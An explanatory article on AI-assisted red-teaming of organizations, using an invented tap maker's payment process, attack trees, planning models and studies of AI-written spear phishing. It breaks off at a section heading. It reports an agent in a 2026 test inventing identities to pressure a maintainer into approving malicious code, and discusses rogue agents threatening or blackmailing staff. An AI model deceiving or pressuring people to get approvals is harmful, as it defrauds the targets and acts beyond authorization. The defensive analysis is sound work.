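# Automated red-teaming of organizations: using AI to find weaknesses in people, procedures and institutions

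## What it means to test an organization rather than its software

Automated red-teaming of organizations means using AI to attack an organization's own people, procedures and suppliers, with its permission, to find the weak spots before someone hostile does. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary", but the term now also covers AI systems that do the same job. The exercise is meant to show the defenders what a successful attack would do to them and which of their defenses hold.

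Most work called "automated red teaming" has a narrower target than an organization. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, mainly cover tests of AI applications, where a tester sends a chatbot many hostile inputs and counts the share that make it break its rules. They also credit red teaming in general with exposing gaps in processes, policies and human behavior, and they describe doing it by hand as slow, expensive and hard to repeat often. Even if automation solves these problems for chatbots, it is far from obvious that it would solve them for a payment department, which is a different kind of target.

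### A company that pays its suppliers

Tarn Fittings, a company invented for this example, makes taps and employs 400 people. It pays about 200 suppliers every week. A clerk enters the invoices and keeps the list of suppliers' bank accounts. An approver releases any payment above $10,000. A help desk resets passwords for staff who have locked themselves out. An outside software firm supplies the payment program and sends an update about once a month.

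Tarn could hire someone to run a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into its systems, premises or accounts within an agreed scope. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, describes a standard method in which testers study the system with full knowledge of how it works, list its possible weaknesses, and then test which ones an attacker could exploit. Everyone agrees on the rules before the test begins.

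In the same catalogue, a red team exercise targets the business itself, which at Tarn means the job of paying the right people the right amounts. The attackers may use email, phone calls or conversation, or read a screen over somebody's shoulder. A threat-led penetration test is more specific. Testers work on the live organization and imitate the attackers it most likely faces, which for a maker of taps means invoice fraudsters.

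Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something harmful or revealing something. Some definitions under NIST's *social engineering* entry cover only tricking people into revealing information, such as a password. Others add fraud and unauthorized access. Tarn needs the broader definition, because a clerk who enters a criminal's account number in the supplier list hasn't revealed anything.

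Phishing is social engineering through deceptive messages, usually emails. The lure is the story used to make the reader act. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one recipient, and voice phishing is done by telephone. A phishing simulation is a harmless imitation that a company sends to its own staff to see how they respond. Some companies add embedded training, a short lesson that appears immediately to anyone who clicks.

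A decision point is a step at which a person or office approves or refuses something. An attacker who gets approval at the right decision point doesn't need to break any software. Tarn has at least four decision points: the clerk accepts or rejects a change of bank details, the approver releases or holds a payment, the help desk resets a password or declines to, and someone in the IT department lets in the monthly update. In other organizations, the decision might concern a code change or a government licence.

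### Four weaknesses that a scan of the code misses

A vulnerability scanner checks a company's machines and software for known flaws. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes security guidelines, says this kind of testing checks for known, insecure assets and "stops there". If Tarn scans its payment program and finds no known flaws, money can still go missing in four ways.

The clerk might make a mistake. An email that seems to come from a regular supplier gives a new bank account. Tarn's rule is to phone the supplier on the number already on file, but the clerk is busy that morning and changes the account without calling. The software has worked correctly, because a real employee logged in with a real password and edited a field that clerks may edit.

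Or the clerk might follow every rule, but the rules might have a gap. Suppose Tarn requires a second signature on large payments but not on a change of bank details, and has no rule about phoning anyone. The approver then signs a genuine invoice for the correct amount, and the money goes to an account that only the clerk has looked at. This is a procedural weakness, a gap in a rule or routine that allows harm even when everyone follows it. The close equivalent in auditing is a deficiency in design, which the US Government Accountability Office's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* defines as a case where a necessary control is missing, or where an existing control would not meet its objective even if it operated exactly as designed.

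The two kinds of failure need different repairs. The office of the North Carolina State Treasurer gives the failure of dual authorization for large purchasing payments as an example of a well-designed control that did not operate. Tarn could fix such a lapse by supervising its signatories, but supervision would not fix the missing signature on bank details, which requires the company to rewrite the rule. A test that records only that the payment went through does not show Tarn which problem it has.

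Someone could also slip a malicious change past the reviewer at Tarn's software supplier. The change would then reach Tarn inside the ordinary monthly update, from the expected sender. This is the only one of the four cases that involves bad code, and a good scanner might conceivably notice something. But a scanner that looks for known flaws will not find one that nobody has reported yet, and the weakness that let it in was in the supplier's review process. Tarn cannot authorize a test of that process without the supplier's agreement.

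The approving office can fail without an elaborate deception. Suppose the approver receives eighty requests every Friday and has time to check that each form is complete and matches a purchase order, but not whether the supplier exists. The usual remedy is to add a second approver. NIST's catalogue, which also calls this two-person control, applies it to handling audit records and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Rotation does little for Tarn if both approvers read the same form and each assumes the other has checked the facts.

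These weaknesses mostly count as "vulnerabilities" in the official sense. NIST's *vulnerability* entry lists well over a dozen definitions from different standards. A few restrict the word to software, but many include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and under those Tarn's missing signature qualifies as much as a programming error does. CIS likewise expects independent penetration tests to find vulnerabilities in "enterprise assets and humans", as well as process weaknesses such as inconsistent staff training.

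### How testers measure the result

Suppose Tarn sends one simulated phishing message to all 400 employees. These are the usual figures, with invented results:

| Measure | Meaning | Tarn's result |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | Share of recipients who follow the link | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| Credential submission | Share of recipients who go on to enter a username and password on the fake page | 16 of 400, or 4% |
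| Reporting rate | Share of recipients who tell the security team | 60 of 400, or 15% |
| Time to first report | Delay between sending the message and the first warning from staff | 9 minutes |

Submitting credentials is closer to real harm than clicking a link. Several of the definitions under NIST's *phishing* entry involve a counterfeit site where victims give away information that lets the attacker impersonate them. But many studies count only clicks, so their headline numbers measure only a step towards a break-in.

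A click rate also means little without knowing how convincing the message was. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives a two-part method for grading this. The grader first counts the cues that might give the message away, such as misspellings or an odd sender address. Up to 8 counts as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The grader then rates premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipient's job, by scoring five elements from 0 to 8 in steps of two. The grader adds the first four (resemblance to a workplace process, relevance to the work, fit with current events, and worry about the consequences of not clicking) and subtracts the fifth, how much warning or training the staff have had on that theme.

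A simulated notice about a late payment, sent to Tarn's finance staff, might score 6, 8, 2 and 4, less 2 for past training, for a total of 18, which is just enough for "strong" alignment. With ten cues in the message, it would rate as very difficult to detect on the scale. The same notice would score much lower on relevance if sent to the factory floor, so the difficulty depends on both the message and its audience.

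The grade makes a large difference to how often people click. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing message to each of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm. Members of the firm's security staff had already graded the messages on the NIST scale. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages, 8.7% of the medium and 15.0% of the hard.

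The gap between 7.0% and 15.0% is 8 percentage points. As a relative change, it is a rise of about 114% from the lower rate or a fall of 53% from the higher one. Relative figures don't show the starting level. "We halved the click rate" could mean that Tarn went from 30% to 15%, which is 60 fewer people clicking, or from 2% to 1%, which is 4 fewer. A company can also lower its click rate just by sending messages that are easier to spot the second time, and Rozema and Davis warn that firms chasing a target of around 2% may end up doing this.

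Even an honest halving may be worth less than it sounds, because an attacker often needs only one success. If each recipient clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a click rate of 7% and ten recipients, that comes to about 52%. Cut the rate to 3.5% and it drops to 30%, a real gain. But for an attacker who writes to a hundred people, the same cut only takes the chance from 99.9% to 97%. (Colleagues talk to each other, so independence is a simplification.)

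This is why the speed of reporting deserves as much attention as the number of clicks. One early report can let the security team delete the message from everyone else's inbox. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 message templates that drew both. The report came first in about half, typically by around 30 minutes, a lead that a team would lose if it read its reports only once a day. The median individual report took 21 minutes to arrive.

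All of these counts contain some noise. Security software sometimes opens links to inspect them, which registers as a click that no human made. An employee who telephones the help desk instead of pressing the report button isn't counted in the reporting rate. None of the four measures covers the approver or the rulebook. For a decision point, the natural measure is the share of false requests that the office approves. For a procedure, there may be no rate to compute, and the only result is whether somebody has found a gap in it.

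### What "automated" can cover

The AI in question is usually a language model, a system that produces text and, with added tools, can search, send messages and run programs. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps toward a goal, using such tools. Either can take over some part of a red team's work:

- gathering public information, such as who works in Tarn's finance department and which suppliers it names on its website;
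- writing the messages;
- holding a conversation, by text or voice, when the clerk or the help desk replies with a question;
- reading Tarn's payment rules and looking for a case they fail to cover;
- choosing the next test in light of how the last one went.

People call any of these "automated", though they differ greatly. In one experiment, a model drafts an email, and a researcher picks the targets, sends the message and counts the clicks. In another, an agent does everything after a human approves the scope. The first gives some evidence about what it takes to write the email, but very little about whether a machine could plan an attack on a company. Reading the rules differs from the rest because it involves no deception and doesn't require sending anyone at Tarn a message.

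An agent that can do all five jobs for a red team could also do them to complete a task of its own. A rogue agent is an AI agent that pursues a goal by means its operators did not authorize and would forbid. It need not be malicious or have escaped. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent in a July 2026 test that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. The reviewer at Tarn's software supplier faces the same kind of decision.

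A bounded service is an AI system with one task, a fixed scope and limited resources. Tarn might run one that reads the payment rules each month, lists the gaps it finds, and stops. It would have no email account and no authority to change anything. The same model could power both this service and a rogue agent, but they would differ in the goal, access and budget that people give them. Some AI safety researchers argue that bounded services could do much of the defending against rogue agents. A red-team agent that can make phone calls and choose its targets freely falls somewhere between the two, which is one reason its permission needs to specify exactly what it may do.

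### Three questions in one

Whether any of this would protect a company like Tarn depends on three separate questions.

A high click rate shows that an AI-written message can fool a clerk, but not whether AI can spot the missing signature on bank details or work out that the Friday pile has led the approver to approve requests without checking them. AI's success in one of the four places is weak evidence that it can succeed in the other three.

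**Does it find the weaknesses an attacker would use?** A model could list two hundred gaps in Tarn's rulebook, nearly all of them harmless, and miss the one that matters. Testers may also have to avoid cruel lures, leave the software supplier alone and stop before any money moves, which are limits that criminals ignore. A rogue AI agent might act differently from both, persisting for longer than a human fraudster and not necessarily seeking money.

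**Can the organization fix its weaknesses in time?** Tarn can change the bank-details rule with a memo, but honest suppliers who switch banks will then wait longer for payment. Clearing the Friday pile requires hiring someone, and better code review at the software firm requires renegotiating a contract. The clerk's busy mornings may have no lasting fix. Each repair depends on the company's schedule of budgets and meetings, while an attacker with the same AI tools can start looking for the same gaps on the same day.

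## Theory: can human and procedural weaknesses be searched for and fixed?

Before Tarn can use a computer to find its weaknesses, somebody has to describe the company in a form that a computer can search. Security researchers were working on this long before language models existed. Their methods represent deceiving a trusting clerk and going through an unlocked door in the same way, as steps toward an attacker's goal.

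### Drawing the attacks as a tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) sets out the simplest method. An analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a page, the ways of reaching it underneath, and the steps for each of those below that. A goal or step is an OR node if any one of the branches beneath it is enough to achieve it, and an AND node if the attacker needs them all. The analyst then estimates what each of the lowest steps would cost an attacker and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

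Here is a small tree for Tarn, with invented costs:

- Tarn pays a criminal's account (any one branch): $500
  - The clerk accepts false bank details for a real supplier: $500
  - Tarn pays a supplier that does not exist (both steps): $1,200
    - The clerk adds the supplier to the list: $800
    - The approver releases the payment: $400
  - The payment program misdirects money (both steps): $20,000
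    - A reviewer at the software firm accepts a malicious change: $20,000
    - Tarn's IT department lets in the update: $0

Suppose Tarn now requires a second signature on any change of bank details, and getting it costs the attacker another $1,000. The cost of that branch rises to $1,500. But the cost of the cheapest attack on Tarn rises only to $1,200, because the attacker can use the made-up supplier instead.

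Schneier's own example, a safe, works the same way. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten somebody. A fix can raise the attacker's cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack, however expensive it makes the attack it targets.

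The sums are easy, but thinking of the branches is hard, and the method offers little help with it. Schneier advises listing every attack you can think of, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". If nobody at Tarn has noticed that the Friday approver doesn't check whether suppliers exist, the second branch will not be in the tree, and the company will think its new signature protects it more than it does.

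### Getting a program to find the steps

Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) automated part of this job in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*. Classical planning is a branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The same team argued in *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (Harp, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) that networks had become complex enough for red teams to need this sort of help.

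The program needs a list of facts, a list of possible actions and a goal. The facts covered the rooms, keys, computers and passwords in the team's imaginary office, as well as its people. One fact was that Greg, an employee, trusts instructions from Adam, the system administrator. For each of the 56 actions, the team specified the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The goal was for Bob, a malicious employee, to learn the contents of a secret document.

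The program then tries actions whose conditions hold, estimates how far each result is from the goal, and follows the most promising one. If this fails, it switches to a slower search that will find a route if one exists. The output is a list of steps. In this test, each list had 18 to 44 steps and took less than five seconds to produce.

The researchers then blocked the first attack, which relied on intercepting a password, with a small change to the firewall and ran the program again. It found an attack in which Bob walked into Greg's office and read the screen over his shoulder. After they took away Bob's access to the office, the program found a direct attack on Greg's computer. Bob had no attacks left after the researchers had blocked seven. When they made Adam malicious as well, the program found two more.

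This is much closer to what a company would want from an automated red team. The second attack did not involve firewalls, and a network specialist might well have overlooked the office door. When the slower search finds no attack, none exists, which no human tester can guarantee.

Finding no attack shows only that none exists *in the model*. Boddy and colleagues reported that their model would need to be about ten times larger for real use, with plans two to five times as long. The largest version they timed, with 231 objects, took nearly three minutes. Computers have become faster in the two decades since, which has probably solved most of the speed problem. The work of writing the description is harder to reduce. Too little detail leads to useless advice such as "take over the server, then read the document", while too much means rewriting the model after every small change to the network.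 A language model could perhaps draft the description from a company's own documents, and that may be where it helps most.

The model also leaves out likelihood, so Greg either trusts Adam's instructions or he doesn't. In a real office, he might follow an odd instruction on a busy Tuesday and question the same one on Wednesday. A defender also can't remove his trust by deleting a line, as they can in the model.

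### Treating trust as a lock

*Portunes* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) represents buildings, computers and people in one model with three layers: places, physical objects (including people) and data. Fixed rules restrict what can be inside what, so a laptop can be in a room but not the reverse.

Every item also has a policy for who may do what to it. A door's policy might admit anyone who holds a certain key. Trust is represented in the same way, with an employee's policy listing the people whose objects she will accept or whose requests she will carry out.

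The analyst next writes down a goal for the whole organization, for example that certain data must never leave a certain server. The program looks for a chain of moves, each permitted by the local policies, that ends with the data somewhere else. A check for rule-breaking would miss such a chain. Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2009) wrote in an earlier report on the model that an insider may defeat the organization's goals "without violating any policies". Tarn's missing signature is this sort of weakness. Dimkov's doctoral thesis, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (2012), traces such gaps to the way organizations turn a general policy into local rules, with different specialists writing the rules for doors, computers and staff.

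To keep the search small, Dimkov and colleagues assume that nobody ever loses an ability, so anyone who can enter a room once can always enter it. In their main example, this cut the number of situations to examine from 600 to 16. The assumption is a sensible worst case for doors but a harsher one for people, because it treats a moment's trust as permanent. The program may list attacks that need two employees to be careless at times that never coincide, so a company using such a tool can expect some false alarms.

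Dimkov and colleagues set up a fair test of whether the search works better than a discussion among experienced people. In 20 penetration tests, half the teams used Portunes to devise their attacks and half brainstormed. The teams' models all had fewer than 50 items, the searches took under ten seconds, and testers carried out some of the attacks the program suggested. The researchers were still analyzing the comparison when they wrote the paper, so it shows that the tool is usable but not whether it is better than brainstorming.

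The European Union then paid for a larger attempt, a project called TREsPASS. According to its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it was needed because finding attacks by hand is too slow and people can't imagine all the possible attacks. The project built an "attack navigator", by analogy with a car navigation system. CORDIS's *Keeping unwanted trespassers out of your information* describes the navigator's map as a model of people, valuable items, locations, the paths between them and the rules on access. The user adds a profile of the attacker, including skill and budget, and gets back the likely routes and the effect of possible defenses. Some of the maps show flows of money and services so that the user can look for fraud, and these would suit Tarn better than a floor plan.

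Christian Probst, one of the researchers, told CORDIS that exact numbers are "usually impossible to obtain", but that the analysis is still useful for comparing options. That seems right. Tarn's tree is no evidence for the $1,200 figure, but it does show that requiring a second signature on bank details has no effect on the invented-supplier attack, under any plausible set of costs.

### Could a prepared defender contain a rogue agent?

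All of this helps defenders search for weaknesses, but a rogue AI agent can search for them too. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) is optimistic about the defenders' chances. He argues that developers can build extremely capable AI as a collection of bounded services, without first building an agent that has open-ended goals of its own. Powerful services could therefore exist before powerful rogue agents do, giving people time to prepare unopposed. A rogue agent that appeared later would be very intelligent by human standards, but it would face defenders with similarly capable AI and a head start.

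The preparation begins with a contest between AI red teams, which design attacks, and AI blue teams, which design defenses. The organizers can give the simulated attackers better methods than anyone has yet, and then give the defenders far more resources. They deploy the surviving defenses before anyone needs them, and keep up surveillance and security measures aimed mainly at physical threats.

Drexler allows that people may build dangerous agents. In a later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that they could "emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the hope lies in an ecosystem of services, including anomaly detectors that might notice a rogue agent causing trouble.

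For an organization like Tarn, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that defenders will have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Any such period is either short or already over, because the agent that tried to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's July 2026 test was not superintelligent, and most companies have not begun to prepare their clerks and approvers even for agents like that one.

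The argument is also much stronger for machines than for people. Drexler's example of solid protection is an operating system with mathematically proven security guarantees, but nobody can prove how Tarn's clerk will behave. Drexler borrows a list of strategically important abilities from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which includes both hacking and social manipulation. The operating system addresses hacking, but his case for a secure world has no comparable example for social manipulation, and he openly sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions, preferences, objectives".

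Part of the argument does carry over. Drexler's defenses limit what an attacker can physically do, regardless of what anyone believes. Tarn could copy this with a payment program that holds all money for a new account for three days, even if the clerk is completely deceived. But some payments are urgent, so somebody at Tarn must have the authority to lift the hold, and an attacker would target that person's decision.

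### What happens when both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders gain when both increase their investment. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, then increase both investments while holding their ratio fixed.

In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, the defender covers only part of what needs protection, and extra attackers get through the gaps. At high levels, the defender has covered nearly everything. In their example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along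 half of it, because an invader can walk around the shorter wall.

A toy calculation (not theirs) gives the same shape. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability x, and the defender finds and repairs each one in time with the same probability. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender doesn't repair it in time, which happens with probability x(1 − x) for each flaw. The chance of at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10.

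If the ten flaws are replaced with ten employees, and a "repair" such as training works at best 80% of the time, the chance of a usable weakness in each person becomes x(1 − 0.8x).

| Effort on each side (x) | At least one usable software flaw | At least one usable human weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 90% |

In software the defender eventually wins, but with people the part of the curve that favors the defender hardly appears. The 80% figure is invented, but any ceiling well below 100% has a similar effect. The optimistic half of the scaling argument therefore depends on whether repairs can be nearly complete and whether they last.

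Garfinkel and Dafoe don't claim that the pattern is universal. They think missile defense probably fails to meet the conditions for it, while defense against swarms of drones may meet them. An organization seems to be a mixture:

| | Software flaw | Gap in a rule | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical repair | A patch for every machine | A new rule for everyone | Training, more time, or a different task |
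| What undoes the repair | A later change to the code, or a machine without the patch | A later change to the rule, or an exception | Tiredness, forgetting, or a new employee |
| What one successful test shows | The attack will usually work again on that version | The gap is there until the rule changes | This person made this mistake on this day |

The middle column resembles the first more than the last, which is the most hopeful thing in the table. Once Tarn requires a second signature on bank details, the old gap is closed for every clerk, including future hires. Somebody still has to follow the rule, so part of the problem moves to the right-hand column, but part of it is gone.

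Training does not carry over in this way. If a fifth of Tarn's staff leave every year, only about half of the people it trained this year will still be there in three years. But a person, unlike a patch, can find a request odd for a reason that no rule covers, and warn a colleague.

### The arithmetic of fifty people

If a message goes to 50 people at Tarn and each has a *p* = 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, or 99.5%. If training lowers the click rate to 8%, that chance is still 98.5%.

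The training cuts the average number of clicks from five to four, which matters if each click does separate damage. But if the attacker needs only one way in, the training has achieved almost nothing. To bring the chance of at least one click down to 50%, Tarn would need a click rate of about 1.4%. To bring it down to 10%, Tarn would need a rate of about 0.2%, or one mistake in nearly 500 messages, and no company should plan on its staff being that good.

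Requiring two people to approve does far more. If an action needs two independent approvers, and each wrongly says yes to 10% of false requests, a false request gets through 1% of the time. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 39%, compared with 99.5% for a single approver. A third approver would cut it to about 5%. (Honest suppliers pay for this. If each approver wrongly holds up 5% of genuine requests, three of them together hold up about 14%.)

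Even a 39% chance of success is not very comforting against an AI agent, which can make a fifty-first attempt with almost no extra effort. But the calculation ignores the possibility that someone will report the message. The same formula applies to reporting, where it favors the defender. If each of 50 recipients reports a message with probability 15%, the chance of at least one report is 99.97%. Even at 5%, it is 92%.

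Suppose we combine the two, so that the attacker makes one attempt after another, each failed attempt has a 15% chance of prompting a report, and a report ends the campaign. With two approvers, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 39% to about 6%. With one approver, it is about 43%. Lowering the click rate from 10% to 8% had a far smaller effect. But the drop to 6% depends on a report actually ending the campaign. If the security team blocks one sender and the attacker continues under another name, the chance of success rises back towards 39%.

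These figures hold only if people err independently, and in an office they often don't. Suppose the second approver tends to trust the first, and approves half of the false requests that the first has wrongly approved. A false request then gets through 5% of the time instead of 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts rises from 39% to 92%. If the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, that chance is 99.5%, and Tarn's second signature adds no protection. Two copies of the same AI model, reading the same form, could easily make the same mistakes.

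Correlation between people's clicks can make a single mailing less likely to catch anyone, but more people click when it succeeds. If all 50 people would click on one day in ten, perhaps the last day of the financial year, and nobody would click on the other nine, the average click rate would still be 10%. The chance that a single mailing catches anyone would also be 10%, compared with 99.5% if people clicked independently. An attacker who can try on many different days will find one when all 50 click.

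Reports have the same problem. If everyone tends to assume that a colleague has already told the security team, a 15% average reporting rate could mean that most messages go unreported. The 99.97% is therefore the figure to trust least, and a company could check it by counting how often nobody reports a simulated message.

### What the defender has, and what the defender may not do

Tarn has its own rulebook, payment records and staff list, and it can ask the clerk what really happens on a busy morning. An outsider has to guess at most of this, but a rogue AI agent may be an insider. If Tarn already uses an agent to process invoices, that agent has read the rulebook too. Bob, in the planning experiment, was an employee, and Portunes also covers insiders, so these older models fit an AI agent working inside a company better than they fit an outside criminal.

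TREsPASS goes further and gives the defender no advantage from secrecy. In its navigator, the defender moves first and the attacker knows what the defender has done. This is realistic for rules that 400 employees have to learn, because such rules are hard to keep secret.

Even then, Tarn has one advantage, because it can change the procedure to remove a path that an attacker, however clever, can only look for in the existing rules. It can also add a repair to the model and search again before asking anyone to fill in a new form.

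However, a tester must stay within an agreed scope, get consent and obey the law, while a rogue agent need not. For example, no legitimate tester will blackmail an approver or threaten a clerk's family. Dimkov and colleagues note that some penetration tests forbid all contact with employees, partly because the outcome is unpredictable.

Most of these limits don't apply to a model. Schneier put bribes and threats into his tree without bribing or threatening anyone, and Tarn can do the same. But it can't get good estimates for those branches, because a company can count how many people click on a harmless email but has no decent way to measure how many would give in to blackmail. The estimates are therefore likely to be worst for the attacks that only a rogue agent or a criminal would try. For these, Tarn has to fall back on comparing designs. For example, a clerk who cannot change a bank account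 alone is less worth threatening, and Tarn can work that out without estimating how often threats work.

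## Experiments with phishing emails written by AI

The calculations so far have used invented click rates. Since 2023, several research groups have measured real ones by having a language model write phishing emails and sending them to people. Click rates for the AI-written emails ranged from about 2% to 56%. Much of that variation probably comes from the choice of recipients and the story in the email, not from the AI.

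### The 54% experiment

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field. They knew they would receive "targeted marketing emails", but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks. The team used models from 2024 and published the final version of the paper in 2026.

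The researchers randomly split the volunteers into four groups. One group received an ordinary spam email about a research workshop, which the team had toned down until email programs let it through. Another received an email the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each volunteer online, wrote an individual email and sent it without human help. The last group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them before they were sent.

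| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. The last column gives the range of true click rates that fits each count reasonably well. A rough margin of error for a click rate *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 54% of 26 people is 19 percentage points either way. (The table uses Wilson's formula, a more accurate version that the researchers also used for their error bars.)

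The AI's emails clearly outperformed the spam, by 42 percentage points, and even with so few people the true gap is unlikely to be smaller than about 20. The claim that the AI performed "on par" with human experts is much weaker, because its emails could be anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts' to 27 points better. The team would have needed about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a true 54% from a true 44%. It had chosen its sample size to detect a large effect, which is adequate for a comparison with spam.

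The evidence on the human experts' phishing is also limited. All 24 people in the experts' group received the same email, an invitation to a research project broad enough to suit any field. For 11 of them, a formatting mistake turned the last 25 words of the email into part of the link. Eight of those 11 (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as planned. The difference may well be due to chance, as the researchers point out, but the exact tie at 54% depends on it.

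The same pair of numbers now circulates as an industry statistic. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 gives 54% for AI phishing. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, quotes industry figures of up to 54% for AI-enabled campaigns and roughly 12% for traditional ones. An early version of the Heiding study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), had been public since December 2024. Two matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the industry figures very probably come from this experiment, although that is an inference. Citing the study and the industry figures as separate evidence therefore probably counts the same 14 clicks twice.

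### A university tests its staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. A week before the first phishing emails, everyone received a message announcing the exercise, with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious.

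The AI started with only each employee's email address. It searched the web for the person, wrote a short profile, and then wrote an email based on it. It found public information on 4,010 employees, and 3,310 of them received AI-personalized emails. For another 100, a senior researcher who specializes in phishing wrote each email by hand, with five minutes to read about the person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset notice written by a person or a staff-survey invitation written by AI.

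The main click rates were 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalized emails and 24.2% for human-personalized ones. The researchers conclude that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from their institute, BIFOLD, gives the factor as 2.4 in one place and three in another.

All of these factors are probably too high. The 3.9% includes more than 3,000 employees with no public information, who received only generic emails. They may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and more of their emails bounced. But the researchers had also picked 600 people *with* public information at random and sent them generic emails as a check, which allows a fairer comparison:

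| Email to people with public information | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 14 of 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by AI | 18 of 264 | 6.8% |
| Personalized, by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, by a person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |

(These rates count only delivered emails, which is why 10.0% has become 10.4%.)

On these numbers, AI personalization multiplies the click rate by about 1.8. The increase is 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over 2, so it is still unlikely to be due to chance. The effect includes more than the use of personal details, because the AI also chose a topic and a supposed sender to suit each person, while each generic email used the same ones for everyone.

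The type of email matters less when there are many targets. With ten recipients who click independently, the chance of at least one click is about 45% for generic emails, 67% for AI-personalized ones and 94% for human-personalized ones. With a hundred recipients, it is above 99% for all three types.

More information about the target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with short or medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the AI carried over fewer concrete facts from long profiles and drifted further from the subject. People with long public profiles also likely receive many unsolicited invitations already, and may click less because they have learned to ignore them.

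### Why the human experts tied in one study and won in the other

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Volunteers expecting marketing emails | Employees expecting a phishing exercise |
| What the AI knew at the start | The person's university and field | An email address |
| Models | Leading commercial models of 2024 | Small models on the team's own computers |
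| Human-written emails | One for the whole group | A separate one for each person |
| Human click rate | 54% | 24% |
| AI click rate | 54% | 10% |

Differences between the recipients probably explain much of the gap in overall click rates, since students who have signed up for emails about their field have more reason to open one than employees who have just read a warning about phishing. But more cautious recipients should click less on every kind of email, so this does not explain why the click rate fell so much further for AI-written emails than for human-written ones.

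Profiling people was harder in Braunschweig than in the earlier study. The earlier tool was given each volunteer's university and field, which made it easy to find the right person, and 88% of its profiles were accurate and sufficient. The Braunschweig tool was given only an address and sometimes combined details of people with similar names. It also used weaker models, partly because the university's privacy rules favored keeping staff data off outside services. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

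The human benchmark also differed. Heiding and colleagues compared personalized AI emails with what was really a human-written mass mailing, while Czybik and colleagues, in Braunschweig, compared them with emails a human had personalized. Only the Braunschweig experiment tested whether AI or a human writes better personalized emails, and the human's emails did clearly better.

That was a win over small models, though, and by late 2026 the models in both studies are well out of date. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but there seems to be no reason why they couldn't do better than one researcher who spent seven minutes on each email. A better model could also read more than five web pages.

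### One email for everybody

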